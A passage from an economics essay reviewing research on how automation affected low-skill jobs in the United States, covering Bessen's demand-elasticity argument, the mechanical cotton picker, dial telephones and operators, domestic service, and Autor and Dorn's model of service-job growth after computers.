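The table applies the rule to an invented mill that pays $10 a day. In both markets, output per worker rises by 25 per cent.

| Invented example | Before | After, in a young market (elasticity 2) | After, in a saturated market (elasticity 0.5) |
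|---|---|---|---|
| Yards per worker per day | 100 | 125 | 125 |
| Price per yard | 10 cents | 8 cents | 8 cents |
| Yards sold per day | 100,000 | 156,250 | 111,800 |
| Workers | 1,000 | 1,250 | 894 |

The same machine adds 250 jobs in the young market and removes 106 in the saturated one. Economists have reasoned similarly about bank tellers and cash machines.

The threshold of one assumes that prices fall in proportion to productivity. As in the shirt workshop, they fall by less when wages are only part of the cost. If wages are half the cost, even a small labour saving adds jobs only when the elasticity of demand is above two. Bessen therefore checked whether prices had followed productivity. The correlation between output per worker and the ratio of wages to prices was 0.98 in textiles. It was the same in steel until 1974, after which energy and materials costs rose sharply. The assumption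 is therefore reasonable over the long run, at least for these two industries.

### Why demand became saturated

Bessen explains the falling elasticity by the different uses people have for a product. In *Automation and jobs*, a short article for the World Economic Forum, he recounts that an average adult in the early nineteenth century had only one set of clothes. Many people wanted more but could not afford the cloth, so each fall in price brought a large increase in sales. By the middle of the twentieth century, most people had full closets and were using cloth for curtains and furniture. Further price cuts made little difference to how much they bought.

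In a simple version of Bessen's model, people have many possible uses for a yard of cloth, with values spread evenly between nothing and $10, and they buy cloth for every use worth more than its price. At $8 they buy for a fifth of the uses, and the elasticity of demand is 8 ÷ (10 − 8), or 4. At $5 it is 1, and at $2 it is 0.25. If automation steadily lowers the price from $10, employment grows until the price reaches $5 and then declines. Bessen proves that the elasticity also drops from above one to below one as the price falls for several other common distributions of value.

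His rough estimates for the real industries follow this pattern. The elasticity fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995 for cotton cloth, and from 3.49 in 1860 to 0.16 in 1982 for steel. The same change came later for cars. In the model, automation and weak demand account for 71 per cent of the textile jobs lost between 1950 and 2011, and 80 per cent of those lost in steel. But they explain only about a third of the textile losses after 1995, mostly because the mills' customers, American clothing manufacturers, were losing out to foreign competitors.

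The model fits two centuries of data closely, but many other models would too. Productivity rose so steadily that its effect is hard to separate from that of anything else that changed steadily, such as incomes or fashion. When Bessen replaced productivity with the calendar year in a simpler version of his calculation, the predictions were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.97 for textiles and 0.99 for steel. He argues that prices played the larger role, since average income rose thirtyfold between 1810 and 2011, while output per hour in textiles rose more than eight hundredfold and prices fell accordingly.

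He also tested the idea on computers. If demand for manufactured goods is closer to saturation than demand for services, computers should eliminate more jobs in manufacturing than elsewhere. From 1984 to 2007, greater computer use was associated with slightly faster job growth outside manufacturing and with job losses within it. When he allowed for lasting differences between industries, greater computer use was associated with weaker job growth in both groups, although manufacturing still did worse. These results support his claim about the difference between the sectors better than the claim that computers added jobs.

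### Which workers get the jobs

The rule's main limitation for unskilled workers is that it predicts employment in an industry, and the industry can grow while they lose their jobs. Bessen's equation has only one kind of worker, and a new machine makes each worker more productive, so the equation leaves out the displacement effect that Acemoglu and Restrepo describe. Bessen accepts that the rule fails once machines replace people completely, because extra sales then create no work for people. He also notes that studies have found that computers affect skill groups differently.

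Automation has rarely eliminated an entire occupation. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. But this count would miss an occupation that lost most of its workers and still existed, and "labourer" is such a broad category that it could hardly disappear.

Unskilled employment also depends on the share of the work that goes to unskilled people. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 workers in the invented mill are unskilled. In the young market, the mill grows to 1,250 workers. If the new machine requires so many mechanics and clerks that the unskilled share falls from 60 to 40 per cent, only 500 unskilled jobs remain. If the machine instead lets the owner replace craftsmen with unskilled workers and the share rises to 80 per cent, the number of unskilled jobs grows to 1,000.

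Between 1850 and 1910, American factories' sales grew quickly and the proportion of low-skill workers in manufacturing rose, and both changes created unskilled jobs. Later, growing sales still added unskilled jobs, but the proportion of low-skill workers fell, which reduced them. Katz and Margo estimate that low-skill workers made up 60 per cent of manufacturing employment in 1920 and 47 per cent in 1980. Manufacturing therefore had to employ about 28 per cent more people in 1980 than in 1920 to provide the same number of low-skill jobs.

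## 1910–1970: farm machines, dial telephones and household appliances

Between 1910 and 1970 the United States lost most of its farm jobs and many of its jobs in domestic service. Telephone companies also stopped hiring most of the young women who would have connected local calls by hand. These are the strongest cases of low-skill work disappearing, although machines were not always the main cause. Other industries kept hiring, so the country did not run short of jobs, but some people who lost their work ended up with worse jobs or none.

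### Farm work

In 1880 more than 40 per cent of American workers were farmers or farm labourers. Deming and colleagues calculate that by 1970 only about 3 per cent were. The share fell steadily, by roughly 4 percentage points a decade, because farmers adopted machines slowly. Steam power made threshing, which separates the grain from the straw, more than a hundred times as productive, but farmers took about fifty years from the 1860s to adopt it fully. Tractors with internal combustion engines followed in the late 1910s and 1920s.

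The number of farm workers a country needs depends on how much its people eat:

farm workers = people to feed × food per person ÷ output per farm worker

Americans who owned one set of clothes had bought far more cloth when it became cheap, but most people can't eat much more than they already do. If the population doubled while machines tripled what each farm worker produced, each person would have to eat 50 per cent more to keep every farm worker employed. If people ate only 10 per cent more, the country would need 27 per cent fewer farm workers. As food became cheaper and incomes rose, families spent a smaller share of their income on food. American farmers also sold abroad, as British cotton mills had done, but exports did not grow enough to save the jobs.

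Some of these jobs were skilled. In Katz and Margo's figures for 1910, farmers and farm supervisors, who needed years of experience, outnumbered farm labourers.

Deming and colleagues' data show which kinds of jobs grew, but not what happened to individual farm workers. Blue-collar work stayed at about 40 per cent of all jobs from 1880 until 1960, but the mix of blue-collar jobs changed. Between 1940 and 1970 construction, installation and repair grew rapidly, while transport fell from 15 to 8 per cent of jobs as cars replaced railways. Office and professional jobs also grew quickly. A farmhand with little schooling could work on a building site, but was less likely to get an office job.

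To compare decades, Deming and colleagues divide all jobs into 20 groups and add up the percentage points by which each group's share rose or fell. If farming falls from 15 to 10 per cent of jobs and office work gains those 5 points, the total is 10. By this measure, 1940 to 1970 was the most disruptive period since 1880, and far more disruptive than the computer age. But it leaves out one of the greatest hardships of leaving farming, having to move to a city.

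### The mechanical cotton picker

Eli Whitney's cotton gin had increased the demand for cotton pickers in the 1790s, and for the next century and a half nobody could build a machine that picked cotton well. International Harvester, a maker of farm machinery, began testing a picker that worked like a vacuum cleaner in 1922. Two years later, according to Invention & Technology's *The Machine That Killed King Cotton*, the company's chief engineer tested a mule-drawn version against a hand picker near Dallas. In 1946 machines harvested 90 per cent of the land under small grains but almost no cotton. In April 1948 International Harvester began commercial production of a machine that pushed wet, barbed spindles through the plant to pull out the cotton.

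Over the next two decades millions of people, many of them Black, left the cotton fields. Mae Bertha Carter, who had lived on a cotton farm, remembered the arrival of the mechanical pickers as "the time we was told to leave the farm". A tenant farmer in Mississippi recalled that people picked the whole crop before the machines came and only the ends of the rows afterwards. Many planters in the Mississippi Delta, however, insisted that they had not displaced a single family. Growers in South Carolina bought machines in 1950 in case they ran short of workers, but kept using hand pickers.

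Economists have also disagreed about whether machines pushed cotton pickers out or better jobs drew them away. *The Cotton Harvester in Retrospect* (Peterson and Kislev, 1986) attributed 79 per cent of the decline in hand picking to higher wages outside farming and 21 per cent to cheaper machine harvesting. *Better Opportunities or Worse?* (Grove and Heinicke, 2003) used better data for 12 states from 1949 to 1964 and found the opposite. Workers did leave for better pay, but growers' demand for them fell by more.

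Pickers' pay supports Grove and Heinicke. Pay for a given weight of cotton fell by 31 per cent after inflation, twice as much as the price of cotton. If better jobs elsewhere had been the main cause, pickers would have become scarce and growers would have had to pay them more. Hourly earnings probably fell by less, because the cotton harvest per acre rose by 81 per cent and a person can pick faster in a heavier crop. But even steady hourly earnings would be hard to reconcile with a shortage of pickers.

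Demand for labour also fell because synthetic fibres and foreign cotton were holding down cotton prices, and the federal government was paying farmers to grow less. In 1958 its Soil Bank programme took 4.9 million acres out of cotton, equal to 29 per cent of the area planted two years earlier. Peterson and Kislev compared only the effects of machines and wages elsewhere, so they could have been right that higher wages mattered more than machines, even though all the causes of falling demand together mattered more than wages.

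The government also subsidised mechanisation heavily, but rejected proposals to help displaced workers retrain or move. Grove and Heinicke suggest that some of these workers stayed nearby without work, which may help explain why parts of the rural South remained so poor. Black workers who moved to northern cities escaped the South's segregation laws, but often found poor housing and schools. Research that Grove and Heinicke cite links the migration to growing segregation in those cities. Heinicke had earlier estimated that the picker accounted for at most a quarter of Black migration in the 1950s.

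### Dial telephones

Cotton growers replaced pickers over about twenty years, but a telephone company could replace a town's operators in a few minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used this abrupt change to study what happened to the operators and to the young women who would otherwise have become operators.

Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard. The work became harder as the network grew, because each new subscriber could call everyone already connected. An exchange with 10,000 subscribers had almost 50 million possible connections. Dial telephones let callers make the connection themselves. Turning the dial sent electrical pulses that moved switches at the exchange to the right line. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began recommending the system for large cities in 1917, and 60 per cent of its telephones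 had dials by 1940.

In 1920 about 2 per cent of American women with jobs were telephone operators, similar to cashiers' share of the whole workforce today. The job was not strictly unskilled, since the companies preferred high-school graduates with good eyesight, a pleasant voice and quick hands, and the pay was near the middle for young women. But it was a common first job, and up to 40 per cent of operators left each year. Feigenbaum and Gross estimate that about one in seven white women born in the United States around 1900 worked as an operator at some point.

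Feigenbaum and Gross searched AT&T's archives and local newspapers, reading more than 26,000 pages, to find when each town converted to dial. Their main sample has 2,846 cities with no more than 100,000 people in 1920, of which 261 had converted by 1940. The dates often differed for reasons unrelated to the local job market. Lawrence, Massachusetts, converted in 1924, while Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, kept its operators until 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross could therefore compare changes in employment in converted cities with those elsewhere over the same years, allowing for differences in population.

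After a city converted to dial, the number of white, American-born women aged 16 to 25 working there as operators fell by 50 to 80 per cent, a loss of almost 2 per cent of all the jobs they held in the city. The occupation survived because the network was growing and operators still handled long-distance and emergency calls. The telephone industry had about 153,000 operators in 1940, compared with 135,000 in 1920, but it now employed mostly older, experienced women. The share of its operators who were young, white, American-born women fell from more than two-thirds in 1920 to little more than a quarter in 1940.

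### Operators and the women who came after them

Young women who reached working age after a conversion to dial were about as likely to have a job as before. Their employment rate rose by an estimated 0.03 percentage points, while the share working as telephone operators fell by 0.66 points. But the employment estimate is imprecise, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from a fall of about 0.8 points to a rise of about 0.9. That range just includes the 0.66-point fall that would have occurred if every lost operator job had meant one fewer young woman in work.

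The jobs they took depended on their age. The table gives the estimated percentage-point change in each occupation's share of working white, American-born women.

| Occupation | Aged 16–20 | Aged 21–25 |
|---|---|---|
| Telephone operators | −1.88 | −1.16 |
| Typists, stenographers and secretaries | +0.49 | +0.55 |
| Restaurant workers | +1.20 | +0.44 |
| Beauty-parlour workers | +0.12 | +0.11 |
| Sales clerks | +0.18 | −0.02 |
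| Other office clerks | −0.21 | −0.31 |

Women in their early twenties moved into typing and secretarial work, which paid about as much as switchboard work, and into restaurants. Teenagers went mainly into restaurants, which paid less. The typical pay of the occupations teenagers held fell by about 2 per cent. Only the changes for operators, restaurant workers and typists in their early twenties are clearly different from zero.

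Existing operators fared worse. To trace women who had changed their names when they married, Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had already linked to census records. They followed about 27,000 operators to the next census, ten years later, and compared them with neighbours of similar age and background who had also been working.

Operators whose city converted to dial telephones were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, a fall of about a third. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to be working at all. Women who still had jobs were in occupations that typically paid about 5 per cent less than those they would otherwise have been in. These averages understate the harm to women who wanted a career at the switchboard, because many operators would have left within ten years anyway.

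A government survey of 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities found that, a year later, 18 were back with the telephone company and 33 worked elsewhere, mostly in shops and offices or at private switchboards. Many had been unemployed in between and earned less than before.

### Why young women still found work

Feigenbaum and Gross considered several reasons why employment among later cohorts might have held up.

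| Possible explanation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Wages fell, so employers hired more women | No clear fall in wages in the 1940 census |
| Would-be operators took jobs from other groups | Young white women's share of the other occupations did not rise |
| Dial equipment created jobs for women | No increase in their other telephone-industry jobs or in private switchboard jobs |
| Cheaper telephone service helped other businesses grow | Telephone charges usually went up, and dialling saved a business less than 1.5 hours a year per telephone |
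| Another new technology arrived at the same time | No matching change in the number of electricians, car mechanics or lorry drivers |

Feigenbaum and Gross favour the explanation that employers found new uses for young women once the telephone company was hiring fewer of them. For example, a doctor who had been unable to find a stenographer might now hire one to take notes on patients. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that had not employed secretaries before. In an earlier version of the paper, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) also found that newspapers carried more advertisements for the growing occupations after a conversion to dial telephones.

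The evidence that employers found new uses for young women's labour is good for secretaries but weaker for restaurant work, the least skilled of the main alternatives. Feigenbaum and Gross found no similar spread of waitresses into new industries, although drugstores were starting to employ them across the country. Lower pay could therefore explain part of the growth in restaurant jobs. The wage data cannot detect changes of less than about 10 per cent, and losing 2 per cent of young women's jobs would probably have lowered wages by much less. The study therefore provides stronger evidence that employment held up than that demand for low-skill work held up.

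Young women's employment did fall after the switch to dial telephones in cities that depended on manufacturing, probably because factories there hired mainly men and had less need for more typists. It also fell in the cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, and it fell further where the slump was worse. Employers who can't sell what their current staff produce have little reason to create new work for others.

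### Domestic servants

Domestic service was one of the largest occupations open to women without much schooling, but it did not grow after the telephone conversions. White women usually preferred office or restaurant work if they could get it. Black women had much less choice, because many employers would not hire them for other work. AT&T employed no Black operators until after 1940.

Household appliances took over some of a servant's tasks. A washing machine replaced hours of scrubbing and wringing, and a refrigerator saved trips to the shops. But a servant also cooked, cleaned and looked after children, so no single machine could replace her. Like self-checkout, appliances made it easier for people to do the remaining work themselves, unpaid.

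The timing suggests that better jobs did more than appliances to reduce the number of servants, at least at first. The census counted about 2 million private household workers in 1930, 2.4 million in 1940 and 1.5 million in 1950. The number rose in the 1930s, even though families were already buying refrigerators and washing machines, because the Depression left women with few alternatives. It fell sharply in the 1940s, when factories and offices needed workers and began to hire women they had previously turned away. By 1970 little more than a million household workers remained. Appliances probably helped families manage without servants once servants became harder to find, but we cannot separate the two effects precisely from the dates alone.

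Other low-paid service jobs did not grow fast enough to make up for the decline. Service occupations as a whole, including cleaning, food service and personal care, fell from 10.7 per cent of US working hours in 1950 to 9.9 per cent in 1980. They grew rapidly after 1980, but the earlier fall suggests that such jobs may not always absorb people who lose other work.

### The automation alarm of the 1960s

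Unemployment reached 7 per cent in 1961, and many Americans blamed automation. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress. According to Deming and colleagues, it concluded that workers would need a guaranteed minimum income as automation spread, but the expected wave of automation never came.

In its 1966 report, the commission blamed the earlier unemployment mainly on weak growth in total spending, not on faster technological change. By then the economy was booming and unemployment had fallen to about 4 per cent. Evidence from the telephone towns also supports the commission's explanation, since young women there found other work except where the Depression had left employers with too few customers.

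Deming and colleagues add that a larger proportion of Americans have jobs now than in 1964, but this is weak evidence about unskilled workers. The proportion rose because many more women took paid work, even though men became less likely to work or look for work. Blue-collar jobs made up a steady share of employment for eighty years, but after 1960 that share fell from about 40 per cent to about 20 per cent by 2010.

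### Counting new kinds of work

People who feared automation in the 1960s could see which jobs machines were taking, but not which jobs would appear later. In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured new work by looking for new job titles in an index of about 35,000 occupational titles, which the US Census Bureau uses to classify people's descriptions of their jobs. When staff repeatedly meet a title that doesn't fit any existing entry, managers decide whether it is common and distinct enough to add. Autor and colleagues compared successive editions since 1930 and removed titles that only reworded old ones.

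Some new titles came from technology, such as airplane designer in 1950 and wind turbine technician in 2010. Others reflected changing tastes and higher incomes, such as tattooer in 1950 and conference planner in 1990. A new title usually appears well after people start doing the work. Orville and Wilbur Wright called themselves bicycle merchants in the 1900 census and inventors of aeroplanes in 1910, forty years before airplane designer entered the index.

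The census does not count how many people hold each title, so Autor and colleagues estimate it:

workers in new titles = workers in the occupation × new titles ÷ all titles

If an occupation has 100,000 workers and 20 of its 50 job titles are new, the estimate is that 40,000 of them do new work. On this basis, about 60 per cent of American workers in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The proportion was 74 per cent among professionals and 46 per cent among production workers.

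The calculation assumes that new titles have as many workers as old ones. Autor and colleagues checked this against individual records from 1940 and found that occupations with more new titles did have more people in new work, but less than proportionately, so the figure of 60 per cent may be too high. The Census Bureau also rarely removes old titles, which means the index cannot measure how much work disappeared.

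The method is also poorly suited to measuring demand for unskilled labour. Autor and colleagues define new work as work requiring specialised expertise, and many of the new titles belong to people with long training. When a company opens an office and hires another cleaner, demand for unskilled labour rises but no new title appears. Their figures are good evidence that the economy keeps creating work, but much weaker evidence that it creates work for people with little training.

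To find out where new job titles come from, Autor and colleagues compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They classed a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks workers performed. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine, for example, matched the work of mail handlers. Patents that resembled what an occupation produced were classed as augmentation, meaning they could make the product better or more varied. A 1999 patent for a method of strengthening fingernails matched beauty workers, whose titles include fingernail technician.

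Occupations with more augmentation patents gained new job titles and jobs. Automation patents reduced employment and did not lead to new job titles. A growing occupation might attract inventors, so Autor and colleagues also used breakthroughs from twenty years earlier to predict later patents, and found similar results. Between 1940 and 1980, factory jobs were heavily exposed to automation, while office clerks benefited from augmentation.

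During those four decades, new job titles appeared in much the same kinds of work that people already did, including factory and office jobs with middling pay. A worker without a college education who lost such a job therefore had a reasonable chance of finding new work at a similar level. After 1980, far fewer new titles appeared in middle-paid work, and for workers with no more than a high-school education, low-paid personal and health services made up most of the difference.

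## 1980–2005: computers and the growth of low-paid service jobs

Autor and Dorn (2012), in *The Growth of Low Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization*, ranked 318 occupations by their pay in 1980 and found that the lowest-paid quarter had grown sharply as a share of American employment by 2005. The top half had also grown, while the second-lowest quarter had shrunk. When computers spread through workplaces in the 1980s, most economists had expected them to hurt the least skilled workers most. According to the usual theory, skill-biased technological change, new technology made college graduates more productive and reduced employers' need for everyone else. This theory fit the growth in the top half but could not explain the growth in the lowest-paid quarter.

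Most of the growth in low-paid work came from service occupations, such as waiter, cleaner, security guard, home health aide and hairdresser. Their share of US working hours had slipped over the previous thirty years but rose from 9.9 per cent in 1980 to 12.9 per cent in 2005. Typical pay in these jobs rose from about $8.20 to $9.60 an hour after inflation. Among workers with no more than a high-school education, service occupations grew faster than any other group of occupations.

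| Workers without college | Share of their hours, 1980 (%) | Share of their hours, 2005 (%) | Change in real hourly pay (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service occupations | 12.9 | 19.8 | +12 |
| Clerical work and retail sales | 22.4 | 20.9 | +8 |
| Machine operators and assemblers | 14.7 | 8.5 | +2 |
| Production and craft | 6.0 | 4.5 | −7 |
| Transport, construction, repair, mining and farming | 29.5 | 31.3 | −2 |
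| Managers, professionals, technicians, finance and public safety | 14.5 | 15.0 | +14 |

Food service accounted for about a third of the increase in service work, and gardening and building cleaning for almost a quarter. Employment and pay in service work both rose, which suggests that demand rose, although economists disagree about how well wages held up. Service workers without college still earned about a quarter less than machine operators in 2005, so someone who lost a factory job and became a cleaner could be much worse off, even though pay had risen in both occupations.

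The jump to 19.8 per cent is also partly due to a change in the makeup of the group without college. People with at least a year of college worked 42 per cent of all hours in 1980 and 62 per cent in 2005, so everyone else's share fell from 58 to 38 per cent. Service work by people without college was therefore about 7.5 per cent of all hours in both years (12.9 per cent of 58, then 19.8 per cent of 38). Service jobs, which need little training, did grow as a share of all hours, but nearly all of that growth came from workers who had spent some time at college.

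### Why computers took over bookkeeping before cleaning

Computers in the 1980s could only follow instructions that a programmer had written out step by step. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) used this limit to predict which work computers would take over. It called a task routine if it followed explicit rules, such as calculating a payroll or putting names in alphabetical order. Mopping a café floor is dull, but it isn't routine in this sense, because the cleaner has to work around chairs, bags and people's feet, and nobody can list every case in advance.

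Economists divided the tasks that computers could not easily take over into abstract and manual ones. Managers and professionals do most of the abstract tasks, which need problem-solving, intuition or persuasion. Manual tasks need flexible movement, recognition of objects or speech, or dealing with people in person, but little schooling. Bookkeeping, filing and repetitive factory work were largely routine and tended to pay middling wages, so computers threatened middle-paid jobs more than the lowest-paid ones.

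*The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, which covers 1960 to 1998, links computerisation to a decline in routine physical and mental work within industries, occupations and education groups. So computers changed what people did in an occupation as well as how many people it employed.

The philosopher Michael Polanyi had described the programmers' difficulty in 1966, when he wrote, "We can know more than we can tell." People can break an egg on the edge of a bowl or recognise a bird from a glimpse, but they can't state the rules they follow. Autor calls this Polanyi's paradox. In the 1980s the roboticist Hans Moravec similarly observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or do an intelligence test as well as an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

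Autor thinks Polanyi's point explains Moravec's. People invented arithmetic and logic as formal systems, so the rules were already written down and programmers could copy them. Seeing, balancing and gripping are evolved skills, and engineers would have to work out from scratch how people do them. Robots have since begun to learn some of these skills from examples, which the office software of the 1990s could not do.

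The economist William Nordhaus estimated that the cost of a standard set of calculations had fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand, and that most of the fall came after 1980. This gave employers a growing reason to replace bookkeepers with computers, while the cost of having a machine clean a hotel room hardly changed.

### Why work moves to where productivity lags

The difficulty of programming a machine to clean explains why cleaning jobs survived, but not why their number grew. An idea published by the economist William Baumol in 1967 helps explain the growth. He considered an economy in which productivity grows in some activities and stands still in others. A string quartet, for example, takes as many musicians and as many minutes to play as it did when it was written. But musicians' pay has to rise roughly in line with pay elsewhere, or they will find other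 work, so concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods. If people keep going to concerts anyway, they spend a growing share of their money on them.

The effect of automation on jobs depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how readily people replace one product with another when their relative price changes. Suppose 50 people each make ten shirts a day and 50 others each give ten haircuts. A new machine then lets each shirtmaker produce 40 shirts a day. A barber could earn the value of 40 shirts by changing jobs, so the price of a haircut rises from one shirt to four.

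| Invented example | Shirtmakers | Barbers |
|---|---|---|
| Before the machine | 50 | 50 |
| After, if people always want one haircut per shirt (σ = 0) | 20 | 80 |
| After, if they keep dividing their spending equally (σ = 1) | 50 | 50 |
| After, if they readily replace haircuts with shirts (σ = 2) | 80 | 20 |

In the first case, the machine moves 30 people into hairdressing without changing how hairdressers work. Labour moves towards the lagging activity if σ is below one. A new shirt is a poor substitute for a haircut, so σ is probably low for many personal services, though people can cut hair or cook at home if the price gets too high.

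Baumol was interested in whole sectors, and the machine in this example only makes shirtmakers more productive. Autor and Dorn added workers with different skills and computers that replace some of those workers.

### Autor and Dorn's model

The model economy produces personal services that need little skill, such as haircuts and restaurant meals, and goods, which include everything else, including banking and higher education. High-skill workers do only abstract tasks in the goods sector. Low-skill workers choose between routine tasks in the goods sector and manual tasks in services.

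Services need nothing but manual labour, and productivity never changes. With suitable units,

Ys = Lm

Goods need abstract labour and routine work, and either people or computers can do the routine work. Writing powers with the sign ^,

Yg = La^(1−β) × X^β

X = [(αr × Lr)^μ + (αk × K)^μ]^(1/μ)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Ys, Yg | Output of services and goods |
| Lm, Lr, La | Manual, routine and abstract labour |
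| K | The amount of computer equipment |
| X | All routine work, whether people or computers do it |
| αr, αk | How productive routine workers and computers are |
| β | How much routine work matters in making goods, between 0 and 1 |
| μ | How easily computers replace routine workers, between 0 and 1 |

The elasticity of substitution between computers and routine workers is 1 ÷ (1 − μ), which is always above one (it is 2 if μ is 0.5), so computers replace routine workers fairly easily. Computers can't replace high-skill workers in the same way. The elasticity between abstract labour and routine work is exactly one, so cheaper routine work makes a manager or engineer more productive.

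The price of computers falls steadily:

pk = θ × e^(−δt)

Here t is time in years, θ is a constant that sets the starting price and δ is the speed of progress. Nordhaus estimated that the price fell by 60 to 70 per cent a year between the 1980s and the mid-2000s. A 60 per cent annual fall corresponds to a δ of about 0.92. As the price drops, firms buy more computers and K grows.

Low-skill workers are all equally good at manual tasks, but some are better than others at routine ones. Let η be a worker's ability at routine tasks, with an average of one, wr the pay of someone with average ability, and wm the pay in services. A worker stays in routine work as long as wr × η is at least wm. Autor and Dorn assume that ability follows an exponential distribution, with many people of low ability and a few of very high ability, so that

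share of low-skill workers in services = 1 − e^(−wm/wr)

If service work pays half as much as an average person could earn in routine work, 39 per cent of low-skill workers choose services, rising to 63 per cent if the two pay the same. People who are very good at bookkeeping stay in it longest.

Finally, consumers get satisfaction u from the services cs and goods cg that they buy:

u = (cs^ρ + cg^ρ)^(1/ρ)

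The number ρ, which is below one, describes their tastes and determines the elasticity of substitution between goods and services, σ = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ). This elasticity has the same meaning as in the shirts and haircuts example.

### When low-skill workers move into services

Once computers are very cheap they do nearly all the routine work, so X grows in proportion to K and the output of goods in proportion to K^β. Before any low-skill workers change jobs, pay measured in goods then grows as follows:

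high-skill pay grows like K^β

routine pay grows like K^(β−μ)

service pay grows like K^(β/σ)

High-skill workers receive a fixed share of the value of goods, so their pay keeps pace with output. Routine workers also benefit from higher output, but they compete with a growing number of computers, which lowers the exponent on their pay by μ. If μ is larger than β, their pay falls. Service workers work as before, but their customers have more goods to offer for the same number of haircuts. The less willing customers are to go without haircuts, the lower σ is and the faster service pay rises.

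Low-skill workers move into services if service pay grows faster than routine pay, that is, if β/σ is greater than β − μ. Dividing both sides by β gives Autor and Dorn's condition:

1/σ > (β − μ)/β

With β = 0.8 and μ = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 0.375, so labour moves into services if σ is below about 2.67. The next table uses these values to show the factor by which pay is multiplied if computer equipment grows tenfold.

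| Elasticity between goods and services (σ) | Service pay | Routine pay | High-skill pay | Low-skill workers move into |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 10 | 2.0 | 6.3 | Services |
| 1 | 6.3 | 2.0 | 6.3 | Services |
| 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 6.3 | Services |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 6.3 | Goods |

Service pay keeps up with high-skill pay only if σ is at most 1. If σ is between 1 and 2.67, service jobs multiply and pay better than routine work, but their pay falls ever further behind that of professional jobs. The condition for rapid growth in the number of service jobs is therefore much easier to meet than the condition for their pay to keep up with professional pay.

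In the shirts and haircuts example, barbers gained jobs only if σ was below one. The limit is higher here because computers replace routine workers instead of just helping them, and the replaced workers look for other jobs. So in the model, services grow partly because customers want more of them and partly because workers have fewer alternatives.

Autor and Dorn solve the model for the very long run, in which every low-skill worker ends up in services if the condition holds. They do not estimate σ for the real economy, so the model shows what could have happened but is not evidence that it did. The model also assumes that everyone has a job and that high-skill workers never take service work. The second assumption fits poorly with the data, since many people with some college education worked in services by 2005.

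### The test in 722 local labour markets

Autor and Dorn could not observe the United States without computers, so they compared 722 commuting zones on the mainland, which are groups of counties where most people both live and work. Waiters have to work in the zone they serve, unlike the people who make the shirts sold there. If the theory is right, zones with a lot of routine work in 1980 should have adopted more computers, lost more routine jobs and gained more service jobs.

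They scored each occupation using the Labor Department's 1977 *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, which rates the tasks in thousands of jobs:

routine intensity = ln(R) − ln(M) − ln(A)

R, M and A are the ratings for routine, manual and abstract tasks, and ln is the natural logarithm. Butchers, secretaries, payroll clerks and bank tellers had the highest scores. Among low-skill jobs, bus drivers, taxi drivers and waiters had the lowest. Autor and Dorn then calculated the share of each zone's workers who were in the most routine third of jobs. This share was 29.4 per cent for the zone at the 20th percentile and 36.5 per cent for the zone at the 80th. The large cities with the highest shares included Detroit, with its factories, and New York, with its offices. Orlando, which relied on tourism, was near the bottom.

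A simple comparison could mislead. If a temporary boom in 1980 drew waiters into a town's factories, the town would start with a high routine share, and when the boom ended its waiters would go back to waiting. Service jobs would grow without any help from computers. Autor and Dorn therefore predicted each zone's routine share from its industries in 1950:

predicted routine share = sum over industries of (industry's share of local jobs in 1950 × routine share of that industry in other states)

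In an invented town, 40 per cent of people worked in insurance and 60 per cent in hotels. If half of insurance jobs and a tenth of hotel jobs in other states were routine, the town's predicted routine share is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.1, or 26 per cent. The method of instrumental variables uses only the differences in routine share that follow from such predictions. This removes the effect of temporary booms around 1980, but it can't remove every other difference between an old factory town and a resort.

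Computers spread faster where more of the work was routine. In each decade, the more routine zone had about one standard deviation more computers per worker than the less routine one. Routine jobs' share of employment also fell by 1.8 percentage points more per decade there.

The main result is that, among workers without college, the share in service occupations rose by 1.37 percentage points more per decade in the more routine zone. The average rise across all zones was about 2.9 points. Adjusting for differences in education, immigration, unemployment, manufacturing, women's employment, age and the minimum wage lowers the estimate to about 1.1 points. The pattern held for men and women, and the estimates were positive for eight of the nine kinds of service work, from child care to security, though some were too imprecise to be conclusive.

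The timing also fits the computer explanation. In the 1950s and 1960s, service jobs grew more slowly in places where a large share of jobs were routine, and in the 1970s there was no clear relationship. A strong positive relationship appeared only after 1980, when computers were quickly getting cheaper. If these places had always tended to gain service jobs, the pattern should have shown up earlier.

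The wage results are more mixed. For workers without college, service pay grew by about 3 per cent more over the whole 25 years in the zone with more routine work. More high-school dropouts were also joining the workforce there, which would normally hold wages down, so the rise is good evidence that local demand for service workers grew. But Autor and Dorn adjusted pay for national inflation, not local prices, and the workers may have lost the gain to higher rents.

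Clerical workers' pay also rose in areas where routine work had been common, even though their jobs were disappearing, and Autor and Dorn admit that this weakens their wage results. They attribute the rise to computers removing the simplest clerical work and leaving the harder part. In its 1976 careers handbook, the Labor Department wrote that secretaries "relieve their employers of routine duties". By 2000 it described many of them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. Average clerical pay could therefore have risen simply because the least skilled workers had left.

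### Offshoring, rich households and other explanations

Firms were also moving work abroad after 1980, and the work easiest to move was often routine. To separate the effect of this from that of computers, Autor and Dorn rated how much each occupation depended on meeting people or being at a particular site. Zones with many jobs that could move abroad gained slightly more service work, but the relationship was weak and changed direction once they accounted for routine work. Because they measured which jobs could move abroad rather than which did, they would miss part of the effect if firms moved only some of those jobs.

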